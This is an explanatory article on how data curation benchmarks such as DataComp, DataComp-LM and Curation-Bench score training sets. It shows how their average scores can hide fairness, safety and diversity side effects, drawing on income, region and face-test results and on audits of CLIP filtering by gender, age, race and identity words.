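# Measuring safety, fairness and diversity side effects in data curation benchmarks

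## How data curation benchmarks work

Data curation means choosing, filtering and mixing the data used to train a machine-learning model. In a data curation benchmark, the organisers fix the model, the training code and the amount of computation, and each contestant submits a different training set. The set that produces the best model wins. "Best" almost always means most capable, and the main measure, the capability score, is usually the average accuracy over a few dozen tests.

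Curation methods can also have side effects, which are changes in safety, fairness or diversity that the average capability score does not measure. For example, a filter that raises accuracy may discard more photographs from one region than from another, or more writing in one dialect than in standard English. The trained model may then work less well for some people, or the amount of abusive text it produces may rise or fall.

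### From the web to a training set

Large models are trained mainly on text and images that crawlers copy from the public web. Much of this material comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes regular snapshots. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered within two weeks. People could not read that many pages, so curators use programs to sort them.

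*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) breaks these programs into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to drop, keep or repeat the document. Most filters are a score and a cut-off, and the cut-off is a judgement call. Language detection, usually an early step, is one example. C4, a widely used English web dataset, includes only pages that a detector gave a 99% probability of being English. Dolma, a later dataset, used a 50% cut-off, which still removed 61.7% of its web pages. Language filtering can have a side effect, because detectors do worse on minority dialects such as African-American English, and a strict cut-off drops more text written in them.

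Rule-based filters discard pages based on surface features of the text. Typical rules remove pages with fewer than five sentences, or with more than one symbol such as "#" for every ten words. Deduplication then removes exact copies and near-copies that differ only in a header or footer, which saves training time and makes the model less likely to memorise passages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion web documents. Language detection and rules leave 38.8 billion, and deduplication leaves 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number, before any classifier scores the pages for quality.

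A quality filter keeps documents that resemble text chosen as good, such as Wikipedia or books. Curators train a small classifier to tell the chosen text from random web pages, use it to rank all the documents, and keep the highest-ranked. The choice of examples matters a great deal. In *DataComp-LM*, a curation benchmark for language models, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept the best-scoring 10% of documents and varied the example text.
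Using answers to instructions and popular explanatory Reddit posts as examples gave results 3.5 percentage points higher on their core tests than using a mixture of Wikipedia, books and linked web pages. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking good training data. "Quality" in this field therefore has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, and a classifier can do well by that measure while giving low ranks to good writing that doesn't resemble the examples.

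Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, place toxicity filters last in the usual order. A toxicity filter removes documents that it rates as insulting, profane, explicit or threatening, using blocked web addresses, word lists or a trained classifier. Word lists are crude and often remove legal and medical pages too. In newer pipelines, the effect of safety filtering can be harder to isolate. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a dedicated classifier for sensitive content and later counts safety again in a combined score with grammar, factual accuracy and information density. An outsider with only the finished dataset could not tell whether a page was removed because of its grammar or its subject.

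Experimenters sometimes test what a filter contributes by using an inverse filter, which removes the documents that the normal filter would rate best. They then train a model on the remaining documents for comparison.

Image collections need a different check because the text attached to a web image often has little to do with the image. The standard tool is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers). Training on 400 million image-text pairs gave matching pairs a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) and mismatched pairs a low one. CLIP can also be used for zero-shot classification, which requires no further training on the task. The user lists the possible class names and picks the one whose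 text is most similar to the image.

CLIP filtering keeps an image-caption pair if CLIP's similarity score for it is at least a threshold t. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) list the thresholds that curators have used, including 0.3 for the dataset LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of its successor. The scores also depend on CLIP's training pairs, which OpenAI collected by searching for 500,000 terms, starting from common words in the English Wikipedia. An accurate caption about something rare in those pairs may well score below t.

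### Fixing everything except the data

Before curation benchmarks existed, it was hard to tell which of these choices worked. Li and colleagues explain that researchers compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, learning rate and computing budget. If a model trained on one dataset beat a model trained on another, the cause might be the data or any of these other differences.

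Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, addressed this for image-text data by reversing the ordinary benchmark, in which the dataset stays put and researchers compete on training methods. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, write the principle as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads

S(D) = E(T(M₀, D)).

Here D is the dataset, M₀ the starting model, T the training procedure and E the test suite. Only D changes between entries, so any difference in S comes from the data, apart from randomness in training. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data that language models prepare, likewise treats the measured result of training on a dataset as the ground truth, regardless of opinions about the dataset's intrinsic quality.

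One weakness of the fixed recipe is that it may suit one dataset better than another. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the dataset from DataComp-LM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original performed better at one learning rate, the setting that governs how far each training step moves the model, but the stricter version performed better at a slightly higher rate. They propose training the small test models at a very low learning rate. When they did this, the ranking of 23 datasets agreed closely with the ranking from a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. Wang and colleagues trace most of the instability to the learning rate, which is consistent with Gadre and colleagues' earlier finding that changing the batch size or the number of training steps barely affected their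 rankings. Still, a side effect that appears under one recipe may not appear under another.

### One entry, step by step

An entry begins with a candidate pool, the collection from which a contestant selects. For the largest version of DataComp, Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion links to images with attached text from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. Classifiers for explicit images and unsafe text removed about 19% of those. The organisers then removed near-copies of the test images, blurred faces, and drew a random 12.8 billion image-text pairs as the pool. Because this filtering happens before contestants select their data, any bias in the explicit-content filter affects every entry alike, and comparing entries cannot reveal it.

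The contestant then picks a subset. A simple approach is to score all 12.8 billion pairs with a large CLIP model and keep the top 30%, or about 3.8 billion pairs. Hong and colleagues report that this corresponds to a threshold t of 0.243.

In the training run that follows, the organisers fix the number of examples used in training at 12.8 billion, counting repeats. They leave the size of the training set open, since deciding how much to keep is part of curation. An unfiltered pool therefore goes through training once, and the filtered set about 3.4 times. One run at this scale took 81 hours on 512 processors. There are smaller versions of the contest for people with smaller budgets, and the smallest takes about four hours on a single processor.

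The benchmark then evaluates the finished model on 38 zero-shot tests, and the average is the entry's score. This filter scored 0.650, compared with 0.621 for the unfiltered pool.

An average score can rise while scores on most of the individual tests fall. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) describes an entry to a contest in which everyone fine-tunes the same vision-language model, here on 1,000 selected examples. The score on one test, LiveXivTQA, rose from 56.8% to 74.5%. Three other scores each fell by about two points, but the unweighted average of the four still rose from about 46 to about 49. The results table shows those losses, but losses inside a single test are much harder to see. Suppose a group of people supplies 5% of the images in one of 38 tests, and accuracy on that group drops by ten points. The score on that test drops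 by half a point, and the average across all 38 drops by little more than a hundredth of a point.

AI agents now curate data too, which has increased the optimization pressure on that average. Kang and colleagues gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 examples, a budget of 10,000 and ten attempts, and returned the scores after each attempt. The best agent averaged 33.7, slightly above two published selection methods designed by people (33.3 and 33.2). In longer sessions, scores kept improving up to 50 attempts. During a search like that, anything the test suite doesn't measure can change a lot without anyone noticing.

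### Measuring the data and measuring the model

Researchers can look for side effects in the dataset, by checking who or what the filter removed, and in the trained model, by testing how it behaves.

The basic measure for data is the pass rate, the share of a group's data that a filter keeps. If a group makes up 10% of a pool and has a pass rate of 20%, while everyone else has a pass rate of 30%, the filter keeps 2 of the group's items and 27 others from every 100. The group's share of the dataset then falls from 10% to about 7%. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter removes data from already under-represented groups at higher rates than data from others. Web data seldom comes with group labels, so auditors infer them from words, faces or web addresses, and some of the inferences are wrong.

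A common measure for models is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group (such as an income band or a region) where the model performs worst. Language models need other measures. Toxic generation is how often a model produces text that a classifier rates as toxic, and toxicity identification is how well the model recognises toxic text when asked to classify it. A filter could improve one and damage the other. Dialect coverage applies to both the dataset and the model, since it includes how much text in a dialect the dataset retains and how well the trained model performs on that dialect.

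How much of a group's data a filter removes does not reliably show how well the trained model will perform on that group. Hong and colleagues confine their audit to the filtering step and say only that omitting a group's data *may* worsen the model's performance on it. The model might lose little if the discarded pairs had useless captions, or if what it learns from pictures of other people carries over. It can also perform badly on a group that keeps its full share of the data, if the remaining examples are stereotyped or all of one kind.

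Good results from testing a model also do not show that the dataset is free of side effects. Tests exist only for groups that somebody has labelled, and a steady accuracy figure for "Africa" could hide the loss of most images from a dozen countries. Some harms do not depend on accuracy. Hong and colleagues, for example, count unequal removal as a representational harm in its own right. When a model does behave badly, its behaviour alone will not show which step is responsible, which could be the crawl, the language detector or the quality filter. DataComp-LM tests models before post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a task, so a side effect could shrink or grow before a user encounters it.

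### What different kinds of evidence show about cause

Some evidence comes from extra fairness or safety tests that organisers run on leaderboard entries. All entries use the same training recipe, so a difference between two of them comes from their data. It can be hard to tell which feature of the data caused the difference, because two entries may differ in size, language and subject at once.

To audit a filter, an auditor runs it on a pool of data, counts what goes in and what comes out, and can attribute the difference to the filter. Audits don't involve training a model, so they take relatively little compute, but they don't show how a model trained on the filtered data would behave.

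The best evidence for an effect on the model is controlled training, in which researchers change one filter, keep everything else the same, train on both versions and compare the results. This is expensive, and researchers mostly do it with small models and few repetitions. Having few repetitions matters because scores vary by chance. When Kang and colleagues drew ten random training sets of the same size from the same pool, the average scores ranged from 31.5 to 32.5, a wider gap than that between their best agent and the published methods. A half-point side effect in a single pair of runs might therefore be due to chance.

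Comparing released models is the least expensive approach because the models are already trained, and it covers systems that people use. But released models usually differ in architecture, size and training time as well as in data, and curation benchmarks are designed to remove this confounding. A pattern across many released models is a reason to run a controlled experiment, but only weak evidence that a filter caused the pattern.

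## What curation leaderboards score, and DataComp's tests by income, region and face

Contestants have little reason to avoid a side effect that doesn't change their score. In DataComp, the image-text benchmark, Gadre and colleagues counted two tests of economic and geographic diversity towards the score. They also tested two models on photographs of faces, but didn't count those results.

### How DataComp calculates its score

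DataComp's score is the unweighted average of 38 results, one per test. In 35 of the tests the model picks a label for an image, and in the other three it matches images with text. Most tests use ordinary accuracy, but a few use other measures, such as the average of per-class accuracies, which stops common classes from dominating.

Three of the tests use worst-group accuracy, which means that only the model's accuracy on its lowest-scoring group enters the average. Dollar Street has 3,503 photographs of household items in homes around the world, including homes without internet access, grouped by income. An answer is correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy). GeoDE has 12,488 photographs of everyday objects, grouped into six regions: Africa, the Americas, West Asia, East Asia, Southeast Asia and Europe. FMoW is also grouped by region, but its images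 are satellite pictures, so it is a weaker guide to how well a model recognises things in people's daily lives.

The score can be written as

S = (A + min D + min G + min F) / 38.

Here A is the sum of the other 35 results, and D, G and F are the accuracies by group on Dollar Street, GeoDE and FMoW. The minimum makes these tests stricter than an average would, because a contestant gains nothing by improving accuracy in homes the model already handles well. But it also hides changes in every group except the worst. If accuracy on GeoDE is 80% in one region and falls from 90% to 81% in another, the score stays the same.

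Dollar Street and GeoDE together make up 2/38 of the score, or about 5%. ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, and six related tests of how well ImageNet-trained models handle unfamiliar images make up 18%. Another five tests, on tasks such as judging distances and finding tumours in tissue samples, make up about 13%, two and a half times the combined share of Dollar Street and GeoDE. These five are almost no help in comparing filters, because Gadre and colleagues found that every model they evaluated was close to random guessing on them, whatever the filter. They kept the five tests because leaving them out made no substantial difference to the results.

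### What a fall on the diversity tests costs

Suppose a new filter lowers the worst-income result on Dollar Street and the worst-region result on GeoDE by ten points each. If the other scores stay the same, DataComp's average over 38 tests falls by 20/38, or about 0.53 points. The loss would be large for people in the affected groups, because the model would fail on one more object in every ten.

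A ten-point loss on both diversity tests would lower a filter's average by 0.53 points, which would change a ranking only if the entries were close. At the largest scale, the two best filters in the main results of Gadre and colleagues scored 0.663 and 0.650, a gap of 1.3 points. The leading filter could take that loss and still be ahead by almost 0.8 points. It would have to lose nearly 25 points on each test to fall level with the second filter. At the medium scale, where the pool has 128 million pairs, the same two filters tied at 0.328, so the ten-point losses would decide the order. Someone reading the leaderboard would see only a slightly lower average, which could have many causes, including chance. Kang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the CLIP filter at the smallest scale, so a fall of 0.53 points there would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in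 a single run.

Gains on other tests can also offset the loss. An improvement of three points on each of the seven ImageNet tests adds 21/38, or 0.55 points, to the average score, slightly more than the loss from the diversity tests. The leading filter, which combines CLIP filtering with a selection by image content, produced gains nearly this large. To select by content, the curators first drop pairs with captions that are very short or not in English. They then sort the remaining images into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures, find the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training photograph, and keep only the images in those clusters. Compared with CLIP filtering alone, the combined filter raised accuracy by 2.8 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.4 points on the six related tests. Those seven gains account for about 0.45 points of the 1.3-point gap between the two filters' average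 scores.

The rules bar contestants from using the test images but let them use the class names and any separate training images that come with a test. Someone could therefore raise the GeoDE result by searching the pool for the 40 kinds of object in that test, without much improving recognition of the thousands of other things that people photograph in the same regions.

Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average over all 38 tests. ImageNet's correlation with individual tests varied a great deal and was sometimes negative. Because ImageNet accuracy predicts the average so well, the average adds little information about any group that ImageNet covers poorly.

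### Results by income and region

Gadre and colleagues also compared each model's average accuracy on the two diversity tests with its accuracy on the worst group. On Dollar Street, the worst group was lower-income households, and models with higher average accuracy had larger gaps between the two scores. The models had smaller gaps than a standard classifier trained on ImageNet but did less well than a model given extra training on Dollar Street.

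The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy in the poorest homes can grow even when both rise. For example, one model might recognise 70% of objects overall and 60% in the poorest homes, while a better model recognises 85% and 70%, which widens the gap from 10 to 15 points. DataComp would score the second model higher, because its formula uses only the worst income band's accuracy. This counts as progress if the aim is to help the worst-off group, but not if the aim is for the model to work equally well for rich and poor.

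GeoDE showed no such trend. The gaps between regions were smaller than those between income bands, and accuracy rose steadily in all six regions as the scale of training increased. The highest accuracy was close to that of a model trained further on GeoDE. These results may differ from Dollar Street's because every region contains both rich and poor households, so regional figures average over the differences that Dollar Street measures. Gadre and colleagues note that classifiers trained on ImageNet are known to have geographic biases, and that their own models may have some that GeoDE doesn't capture.

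The models in these comparisons differed in training scale as well as filter, so the widening gap on Dollar Street may come partly from more computation. Controlled training would separate the two effects, and researchers have done this for English-only filtering.

If a filter leaves some kinds of image under-represented, one remedy is to repeat the rare ones until every kind is equally common. Gadre and colleagues tried this by running a detector for 1,203 object categories over the medium pool and sampling equally from each category. The average score fell from 0.258 to 0.141. They think this happened because CLIP learns by treating every other pair in a batch as a mismatch. When rare images are repeated many times, copies of the same pair end up in the same batch, and the model learns to push an image away from its own caption. They did not try balancing by region or income, but it may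 well have the same problem wherever a group has few images.

### Results on photographs of faces

For the face tests, Gadre and colleagues used FairFace and UTKFace, two collections of photographs labeled by race, gender and age. They had a model from each of the contest's two tracks predict these labels without further training.

The first model, called the filtering model below, came from the track in which contestants select only from the supplied pool. It was trained on 1.4 billion pairs chosen by the leading filter described above. The second came from the "bring your own data" track, where contestants may add data from outside the pool. Its training set combined the CLIP-filtered pool with four outside collections, including Reddit images and stock photographs, and repeated the outside data six times. The two models' overall scores were close, at 0.663 and 0.649.

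The table gives FairFace results in percent. The gender columns show how often the model assigned the wrong gender, and the last two columns show how often it assigned a crime-related label. "Own data" refers to the model with outside data.

| FairFace label | Men, gender errors: filtering | Men, gender errors: own data | Women, gender errors: filtering | Women, gender errors: own data | Crime label: filtering | Crime label: own data |
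|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 8.7 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 9.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino/Hispanic | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 17.0 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 19.3 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

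The filtering model mistook about one in five Black and East Asian men for women, but fewer than one in ten White men. The model with outside data made fewer errors on men in every group, and about half as many on Black, Southeast Asian and East Asian men. But the error rate for Black women rose from 4.6% to 10.8%. Overall accuracy on gender rose from 91.7% to 93.9%, so a reader who saw only that figure would have missed the worse results for Black women.

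The crime labels come from a test that OpenAI used on the original CLIP. The model chooses between phrases that combine race and gender, such as "black woman", and the labels "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The rate in the table is the share of faces for which the model chose one of those three labels. The filtering model gave a crime label to 24.3% of White faces and 4.4% of Black faces. With outside data, the rate fell to 16.8% for White faces and rose to 18.4% for Black faces. For Southeast Asian faces, it rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. The simple average of the seven rates rose from about 13% to 24%. In a parallel test with labels such as "animal" and "gorilla", neither model chose a non-human label for more than 0.2% of any group.

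These rates don't directly measure how strongly a model associates a group with crime, because a model can also pick a crime label when it is bad at matching faces to the other phrases. The model with outside data was worse at telling White from non-White faces on FairFace (76.5% accuracy against 86.4%), which could explain part of the increase. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because on UTKFace the two models were equally good at that task (86.1% and 86.2%) and the crime-label rate for Black faces still rose from 6.8% to 12.8%.

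The worst-served group also differs between the two collections. Among men on FairFace, the filtering model made the most gender errors on Black faces. On UTKFace, Black men had the lowest error rate of any group of men, at 4.6%, and Asian men had the highest, at 26.9%. A benchmark that used only one collection could therefore misidentify the group that most needs attention.

### What the face tests cannot show

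The largest problem is that face blurring differed between the two models' training data. Gadre and colleagues blur faces in the supplied pool by default to protect privacy, but left the outside collections unchanged. The models also differed in their filters, their sources and how often the data repeated. Any of these differences could have caused the changes in the table.

Blurring does not remove all information about faces. In a check of 3,293 images, the face detector had a recall of about 91%, so some faces stayed sharp. Gadre and colleagues suggest that the filtering model may have learned from these faces, from clothing and surroundings, or from skin colour still visible after blurring. They also checked the detector for bias and found that it located the central face in every FairFace validation image. That is reassuring, although faces in clear single portraits are easier to detect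 than those in the crowded or badly lit pictures common on the web.

DataComp trained models on the same data with and without face blurring, at the medium scale. For a filter that keeps the top 30% of image-text pairs by CLIP score, blurring lowered the average over the 38 tests by only 0.3 points. The comparison covers ImageNet and the average, but not FairFace or UTKFace. Little in the 38 tests depends on recognising faces, so the small drop is almost no evidence of how blurring affects the errors in the table. Running the face tests on those pairs of models would have separated the effect of blurring from the effect of the outside data.

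The face tables also have no unfiltered baseline, so they don't show whether the leading filter reduced the problem or made it worse. It would have reduced the problem if a model trained on the whole pool had given crime labels to 30% of White faces, but made it worse if that model had given them to 10%. The published figures are good evidence that two datasets with similar scores can produce models that label faces very differently, but they don't show that filtering caused the difference.

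Gadre and colleagues object to the labels because race and gender are not fixed categories that can be read from a photograph, and a person may identify differently from what an annotator assumed. One of their summary figures reduces race to "white" and "non-white" so that readers can compare it with earlier work. They included the tests for continuity with the work on CLIP, hope that others will design better ones, and reject the use of such models for any decision about people. These objections weaken the gender results more than the crime results, because "criminal" is the wrong label for a face whatever the person's race or gender.

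### Safety screening before the contest starts

Before the contest began, the organisers screened the downloaded pairs for safety and removed about 19% of them. Contestants are not scored on this screening. The organisers used a text classifier to rate each caption for seven kinds of harm, including insults, threats and sexual content, and discarded the pair if any rating was above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used an image classifier to look for explicit pictures.

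Both classifiers have known weaknesses. In spot checks, Gadre and colleagues found that the text classifier had trouble with captions in several languages, acronyms and innuendo. They kept its cut-off at 0.1 even though some explicit captions still passed, because a lower one would have removed many more harmless captions. They also found that the image classifier, at a cut-off of 0.1, flagged 14.4% of 40,000 random images, while Google's commercial classifier flagged 3.5%.

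A strict cut-off is defensible in a dataset that anyone can download, but it raises a fairness question if it removes more harmless images of some groups than of others. For instance, if the classifier flags harmless photographs of women more often than similar photographs of men, every contestant starts with a pool that has too few photographs of women, and no filter can put them back. To measure the loss, the organisers would have to compare the image-text pairs for each group before and after screening, as auditors have done for DataComp's CLIP filter.

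In the track that allows outside data, safety is a condition of entry. Contestants list the safety steps they took, and the organisers may run their own checks and disqualify an entry. An entry that barely passes is then scored on the same 38 tests as one that is far safer than required, and none of those tests measures how a model handles explicit or hateful images.

### What later DataComp entries report

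People who publish new filters for DataComp usually follow the organisers' results table, which has columns for ImageNet, six related tests, a varied group of classification tests called VTAB, retrieval, and the overall average. Dollar Street and GeoDE affect only the average, so readers can't work out their individual results from the table.

*Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) uses this format for FLYT, a method that uses data like that in the tests to learn which pairs to keep. In each step, a scoring model gives every pair in a batch a weight. A CLIP model takes one training step on the weighted batch and then classifies ImageNet training photographs. The error on those photographs passes back to the scoring model, which learns to give more weight to the pairs that reduced it. A second version learns to combine 12 scores, most of them from earlier filters.

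Their best-known result is 40.1% accuracy on ImageNet at the medium scale, 1.9 points above the previous best. The same dataset averaged 37.5% over all 38 tests, 1.3 points below the best leaderboard entry at the time. Much of the competition is therefore over ImageNet accuracy alone, where the diversity tests don't count.

FLYT also shows that variety in a dataset can trade off against ImageNet accuracy. Shechter and Carmon sample pairs by score and lower a pair's chances each time they pick it. With a mild penalty, the dataset had 25.7 million different pairs, some repeated up to 56 times. With a stronger penalty, it had 29.4 million. The more varied dataset did slightly worse on ImageNet (39.5%) and slightly better on the overall average (37.8%). They found the same pattern when they kept the top 20% of pairs instead of the top 10%. Variety here means the number of different pairs, which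 may or may not bring in more kinds of people and places, and the results don't include the accuracies by income or region that would settle this. They also tried adding training data from 22 of DataComp's tests to the ImageNet photographs, and saw no significant difference.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a little more detail in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*. Their filter, UniFilter, is a small multimodal model that rates image-text pairs from 0 to 3. They trained it on captions that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote for real web images at four levels of quality, from completely unrelated to detailed and accurate. Training on the top-rated 30% of pairs gave an average score of 34.3% at the medium scale, close to the 34.5% of DFN, a strong earlier filter. A bar chart compares the two filters on each of the 38 tests, including the diversity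 tests, but shows only one result per test for each filter. Their discussion is about the average and the gains in retrieval.

All later entries also have less data to choose from, because DataComp distributes links to images, not the images themselves, and the links stop working over time. Shechter and Carmon could download 119 million of the 128 million pairs in the medium pool. Wang and colleagues obtained 99.6 million, and by June 2024 more than a fifth of the links were dead. For the smallest pool, Kang and colleagues recovered 8.8 million of 12.8 million pairs. The organisers' CLIP filter originally scored 32.8%, and it scored 31.5% when the UniFilter team repeated it on the remaining pairs.

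Researchers deal with dead links by rerunning the older filters on the reduced pool, which makes the comparison of averages fair but doesn't make the pool representative. If websites in some countries disappear faster than in others, later contestants start with a less diverse pool, and their models may do worse on some regions for reasons unrelated to any filter. Dead links removed 31% of the pairs in the smallest pool, more than the 19% removed by safety screening.

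### DataComp-LM

DataComp-LM, the benchmark for language models by Li and colleagues, includes some tests of bias and privacy among its 53 tests, but they do not count towards its main score. That score, called Core, averages 22 tests that give steady results even for small models. Li and colleagues first rescale each result so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect performance gives 1. The 22 tests cover areas such as common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and none of them measures toxicity either.

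Four of the other 31 tests are relevant to safety or fairness. One is BBQ, a set of questions about people from groups that are often stereotyped. Two are the female-pronoun and male-pronoun versions of Winogender, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people's occupations. The fourth tests whether the model can recognise sensitive information in business text. All four count only towards a secondary score, Extended, which averages all 53 tests. If the rescaled score on each of the four fell by ten points, Extended would fall by 40/53, or about 0.75 points, and Core would not change.

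Averaging these tests also limits what they can show. If a model gains five points on male pronouns and loses five on female ones, the changes cancel out, although Winogender was designed to find that difference. Some BBQ questions contain the answer, while others give too little information and the correct response is to say so. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds, so a model that reads better but relies more on stereotypes could keep the same score. The privacy test measures whether a model recognises sensitive information, not whether it reveals any. No test in the suite measures toxic generation, so a contestant could remove a toxicity filter and see no direct effect on either score.

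Small models often score close to chance on such tests, and a test that every entry fails adds only noise to a ranking. This is a practical reason to leave the tests out of Core, but it doesn't justify leaving their results unreported, especially for larger models that can do the task.

### When AI agents do the curating

Curation-Bench, by Kang and colleagues, gives coding agents a pool of examples and several attempts to curate it. Its main score is the average of eight tests for models that answer questions about images. The tests cover general visual questions, university-level subjects, mathematics, reading text in pictures, and hallucination, which means describing things that aren't there. None measures fairness or toxicity. A smaller version uses DataComp's 38 tests, on which the agent averaged 16.6% and CLIP filtering averaged 14.7%. Dollar Street and GeoDE together make up their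 usual 5% of that score, but Kang and colleagues published only the average.

The hallucination test illustrates how agents treat a property with a small weight. An agent keeps a new dataset if the average improves and otherwise returns to an earlier one. In the most successful session, the agent selected examples on which the model had a high error, then removed the most extreme of these as probable noise. The average rose from 33.7 to 34.9, but the hallucination score fell from 31.1 to 29.2. The agent wrote in its log that the removed examples might have been correcting hallucinations, but it kept the new dataset, as the task required.

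In a different session, the agent used very few images from COCO, the largest source in the pool. The hallucination result rose to 35.1, the highest in any session for which Kang and colleagues list individual test results. The agent discarded that dataset because its average, 32.8, was below its previous best of 33.3. Both decisions were correct under the benchmark's rules, because hallucination counted for one eighth of the average and gains on other tests outweighed it.

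Agents can also remove a whole kind of data. About 6% of the pool consisted of text-only conversations, and in several sessions the agent dropped all of them, either on its first attempt or after a few. This often raised the average score. But these conversations might also teach a model how to decline a harmful request or talk to someone in distress, and none of the eight tests would detect the loss of either ability.

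Kang and colleagues warn that datasets curated by agents may amplify biases or lose under-represented examples. They recommend keeping some tests hidden from the agent and having people or programs review each dataset for representation, safety and licensing before anyone uses it for training. The benchmark itself does not carry out this review. It does automatically check for leaked test questions, and blocks a dataset if at least 10% of its entries match them exactly or at least 20% nearly match. A check on representation could be added at the same step.

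The benchmark saves the selection script, the list of chosen examples and the result of each test for every attempt, which would make such a review easier. An auditor could go back through a session, calculate the pass rate for each source or group, and find the attempt in which a group's data disappeared.

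## Audits of image-text filters: whose images are removed

Hong and colleagues calculated pass rates of this kind for DataComp's CLIP filter. They ran the filter on the smallest version of the pool, using the organisers' large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) and threshold of 0.243, and it kept 3.84 million of the 12.8 million pairs. They guessed the group labels from captions, faces or web addresses, and groups labelled this way are called imputed groups.

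### Pass rates and exclusion amplification

If a group g has n_g pairs in the pool and k_g pairs in the filtered dataset, its pass rate is

p_g = k_g / n_g.

For two groups a and b, it follows that

k_a / k_b = (n_a / n_b) × (p_a / p_b).

The left side is the ratio of the groups after filtering, and the right side is their ratio before filtering multiplied by the ratio of their pass rates. Exclusion amplification occurs when group a starts out larger and also has the higher pass rate. If the larger group has the lower pass rate, the filter narrows the gap.

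For gender, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Male-labelled images outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. A male-labelled image was therefore about 15% more likely to pass the filter than a female-labelled one (1.639 / 1.421 ≈ 1.15).

They also report that the male pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher. Since this is a 15% relative difference, the pass rates must be roughly 25% for women and 29% for men. Both are close to the overall rate of 30%, so the published figures are consistent. Women's share of these images fell from 41% to 38%.

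A second labelling method gave a smaller gap. It uses CLIP's vectors to compare each face with photographs of 597 people who had reported their own gender and race, then assigns the most common label among the nearest matches. With this method, 608 of 2,444 images labelled female (24.9%) passed, compared with 847 of 3,070 labelled male (27.6%). The 2.7-point difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

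### Results by age and race

The gender gap changes direction with age. Among faces that Rekognition judged to be under about 20, female-labelled images were more common and passed the filter more often, while both were true of male-labelled images at older ages. The filter therefore amplified the existing imbalance in both age groups, removing a larger share of images of boys and of older women.

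The age labels are much less reliable than the gender labels. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Amazon's service on photographs of celebrities and found that it was right about gender 99.75% of the time but about age only 58.40% of the time, even with an eight-year margin. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) checked the same service by hand and found that almost all the age errors fell in a neighbouring age band, and that error rates varied by race. Errors like these make it less certain at what age the pattern reverses, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between teenagers and people in their sixties.

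The results by race don't follow the same pattern. Asian-labelled faces had the lowest pass rate, followed in ascending order by White, Latino and Black faces. Under exclusion amplification, White-labelled faces would have had the highest pass rate, because they made up 66.8% of the labelled images in the pool. Relative to White faces, the filter slightly increased the number of Black faces and reduced the number of Asian faces. It also passed 35% of images labelled as Black men but only 29% of those labelled as Black women.

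A group can have a high pass rate and still be portrayed badly, because the pass rate measures how many images are kept, not what their captions say. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly 200 million people in a dataset that its curators had already filtered with CLIP. Black people appeared with crime-related captions 51% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. The study didn't compare the dataset with an unfiltered version, so it doesn't show whether CLIP filtering strengthened those associations.

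### Identity words in captions

Hong and colleagues also searched the captions for words that name a gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the filter at much lower rates than captions with other identity words. Audits of text filters have found a similar pattern with lists of banned words, but CLIP was not built to detect offensive language.

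These rates are comparable only with each other. Captions that mention "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, which seems to contradict the results for faces. But these captions are usually in English and often describe a person in the picture, and both probably raise their CLIP scores. Keywords can also match unintended meanings. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from the analysis after finding that the words mostly described clothes.

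Captions with words such as "technology", "career" and "person" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned men, while those with words such as "queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often when they also mentioned women. These examples come from lists of the 20 largest differences in each direction among words found in at least 100 captions, so a few of the differences may be due to chance, but many match familiar stereotypes.

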